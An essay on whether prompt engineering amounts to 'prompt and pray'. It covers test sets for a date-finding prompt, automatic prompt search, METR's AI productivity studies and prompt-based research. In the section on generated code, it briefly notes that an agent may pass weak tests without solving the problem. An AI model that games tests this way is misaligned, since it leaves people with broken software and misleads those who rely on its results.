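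The sample is small, and the study first appeared in 2024, so the models were much weaker than today's. Reiter had a similar experience more recently. He writes in *Software engineering of prompts* that he doesn't feel in control of a prompt-based system, and that building one is more like "randomly manipulating a super-complex artefact" and hoping it gives the right answer. He worries most about maintenance, because a company that sells access to a model can retire it, and a prompt that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. He also points out that people who can't program can now build simple tools for themselves, and even a flawed tool may be much better than none.

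The second premise is largely true, but it doesn't follow that success is luck. Surgeons used ether for decades without knowing how it worked, because they could observe what it did to patients. Similarly, a developer can measure how often a prompt works without knowing why.

### Testing a prompt that finds dates

Suppose a housing office wants software to record the date on which each incoming letter was written. A developer writes the prompt "Find the date in this letter", tries it on three letters, gets three correct answers and puts it to work. This is "prompt and pray". A more careful developer, using the invented figures below, could do the following:

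1. **Write a test set.** The developer collects 200 old letters. Two employees separately note the correct date for each and settle any disagreements. The developer puts 100 of the letters aside without looking at them.
2. **Measure.** On the other 100 letters, the first prompt gets 78 right. In ten cases the model picks another date, such as a deadline. In seven it reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April. In five it invents a date for an undated letter.
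3. **Revise.** The new prompt asks for the date on which the writer wrote the letter, explains that the day comes before the month, and tells the model to answer "none" if there is no date. It also requires every answer in the same format, so that a program can check it. UW PLSE's *How To Work With LLMs Without Losing Your Mind* (2026), a blog post from a university research group, recommends structured output of this kind.
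4. **Measure again.** The new prompt gets 96 right. It fixes 19 mistakes but gets one letter wrong that the old prompt got right.
5. **Test on unseen letters.** The developer runs both prompts on the 100 letters put aside earlier.

| Prompt | Letters used for revision | Unseen letters |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 78% | 77% |
| Revised version | 96% | 91% |

The revised prompt is clearly better, but 96% overstates its accuracy because the developer wrote the new rules to fix mistakes in those letters. The unseen letters give a fairer estimate of 91%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95%. If the office receives 10,000 letters a year, it should expect roughly 900 wrong dates. That error rate may be acceptable for sorting an archive but not for calculating legal deadlines.

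If the developer studies the nine remaining mistakes and changes the prompt again, those 100 letters are no longer unseen, and the next test needs new ones. The test set also makes Reiter's maintenance problem easier to manage, because when the model changes, the developer can rerun all 200 letters and find out the same day whether the prompt still works.

### Automatic prompts and fixed rules

Software can also revise prompts. With the programming toolkit DSPy, a developer supplies examples and a way to score the answers, and the software searches for a prompt that scores well. One of its methods runs the model on the training examples, keeps those it handles correctly and adds some of them to the prompt as demonstrations. *Stop Saying 'Act as a...'* (2025), a blog post that recommends DSPy, calls the result "mathematically optimized". This overstates the result, because the software finds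 only the best prompt among those it has tried.

IEEE Spectrum's *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead* describes an early test of this idea at the software company VMware. Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi tried 60 prompt combinations on three models using school mathematics problems. They found no consistent pattern, and even asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the results worse. Automatically generated prompts beat the best handwritten ones in almost every case and took hours to find instead of days. One of the winning prompts unexpectedly improved a model's arithmetic scores by telling it to "plot a course through this turbulence", as if it were on *Star Trek*.

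Automatic search makes unseen test cases even more important. If 50 prompts all have a true accuracy of 85% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 92% on 100 letters by chance. A developer who reports that score makes the same mistake as a company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result.

Another remedy is to give the model less to decide. In the housing office, ordinary code can reject impossible dates such as 30 February and dates after the letter arrived, and pass those letters to an employee. Rasa gives the example of a customer who needs to reset a password. The company already knows the steps, so having an LLM work them out each time only adds cost and risk.

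Critics of fixed rules reply that nobody can write a rule for every unusual request. O'Reilly's article on "prompt and pray" suggests letting the model handle rare, low-risk requests while the company keeps a record of them. When one type of request becomes common or important, developers write and test a fixed procedure for it. This is sensible, but the model still has to work out what the customer wants. If it mistakes a complaint about a late parcel for a request to cancel, even well-tested code will cancel the order, so developers also need a test set for how the model interprets requests.

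### Software written by prompting

For generated code, the equivalent of the letters is a set of tests that an agent's code must pass before anyone accepts it. The agent can rewrite the program many times, and no one has to trust the prompt that produced it. The tests must be good, because an agent may pass a weak test without solving the problem. A person still has to decide what the program should do.

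The best evidence that programmers can misjudge how well prompting works comes from METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

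This shows that a feeling of progress is poor evidence of progress. It doesn't show that the AI's code was bad, because the developers corrected it and it went through the projects' normal review. The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they had less to gain from help, and many had never used Cursor, the main AI tool in the study.

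*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. The experiment included 57 developers, ten of them from the first study.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
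| Second study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

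Later evidence suggests larger gains but is less direct. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, perhaps because AI encourages people to do extra tasks that matter less. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier study, reported the smallest increases in value. Self-assessments like these were wrong in 2025, so they can't establish how much AI helps.

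METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of developers choosing their own tasks by giving everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. No one worked without AI, so the study measures how much the tools improved, not how much they help overall.

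Faster coding leaves more code to check. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than the amount of finished software. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision. Reviewers were doing the checking that "prompt and pray" leaves out, which used up some of the time AI had saved.

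### Research by prompting

Researchers now use LLMs to label large collections of text, such as thousands of customer complaints. *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop* warns that someone who keeps changing the prompt until the labels look right may be fitting the labels to the theory they want to prove. For example, if a researcher tries 20 prompts, and each has an independent 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't real, the chance that at least one will show such an effect is 64%.

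The article recommends that at least two people agree on what counts as a good answer before they change the prompt. In one example, researchers wanted a model to produce five different versions of a question without changing its meaning. They needed three rounds of discussion to define "different" and "same meaning" clearly enough to agree on the results. The first prompt met their criteria about 50% of the time, below the 75% target they had set in advance, and two more rounds of revision raised this to at least 80%. A senior researcher then tested the prompt on random samples but also made small changes to it, so this was not quite a clean test on unseen data.

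In the article's other example, the researchers used GPT-4 to sort the reasons people use a chatbot. Two new people labelled fresh data by hand, and their labels largely matched GPT-4's. The researchers then got similar results from two freely available models. This is a useful precaution because nobody can repeat a study that depends on a closed model once its owner has changed or retired it.

Wording can also distort comparisons between models. Sclar and colleagues found that when one version of LLaMA-2 beat another by at least two points, switching to a different prompt format had a 14% chance of reversing the result by at least two points. A narrow win under a single prompt may therefore show only that the prompt suits one model better.

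None of this supports Roth's estimate that half of AI papers are "a bag of prompts". Readers can judge a paper by checking how many prompts the researchers tried, whether they tested the final prompt on new data, and whether another model gives similar results.

### The criticism that survives testing

The "prompt and pray" charge is fair against anyone who releases a product or publishes a result after trying a few examples, but not against a developer who has measured a prompt on unseen cases, or against code that passes good tests. But testing has limits, and part of the criticism still applies to careful developers.

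Testing can miss rare mistakes. If the housing office's prompt handled 300 unseen letters without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 letters, the developer would need to test about 3,000 letters without an error. A system that makes medical or financial decisions may need a much lower error rate, and each test case may need an expert to supply the right answer.

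The other limit is that a test covers only the kinds of cases in it. If the office began receiving letters from Americans, who write the month first, the rule that fixed seven mistakes would cause new ones. An engineer can use the theory of structures to calculate whether a bridge will hold a load it has never carried. Developers have no comparable theory for prompts, so when the letters change, they have to collect new ones and test again.
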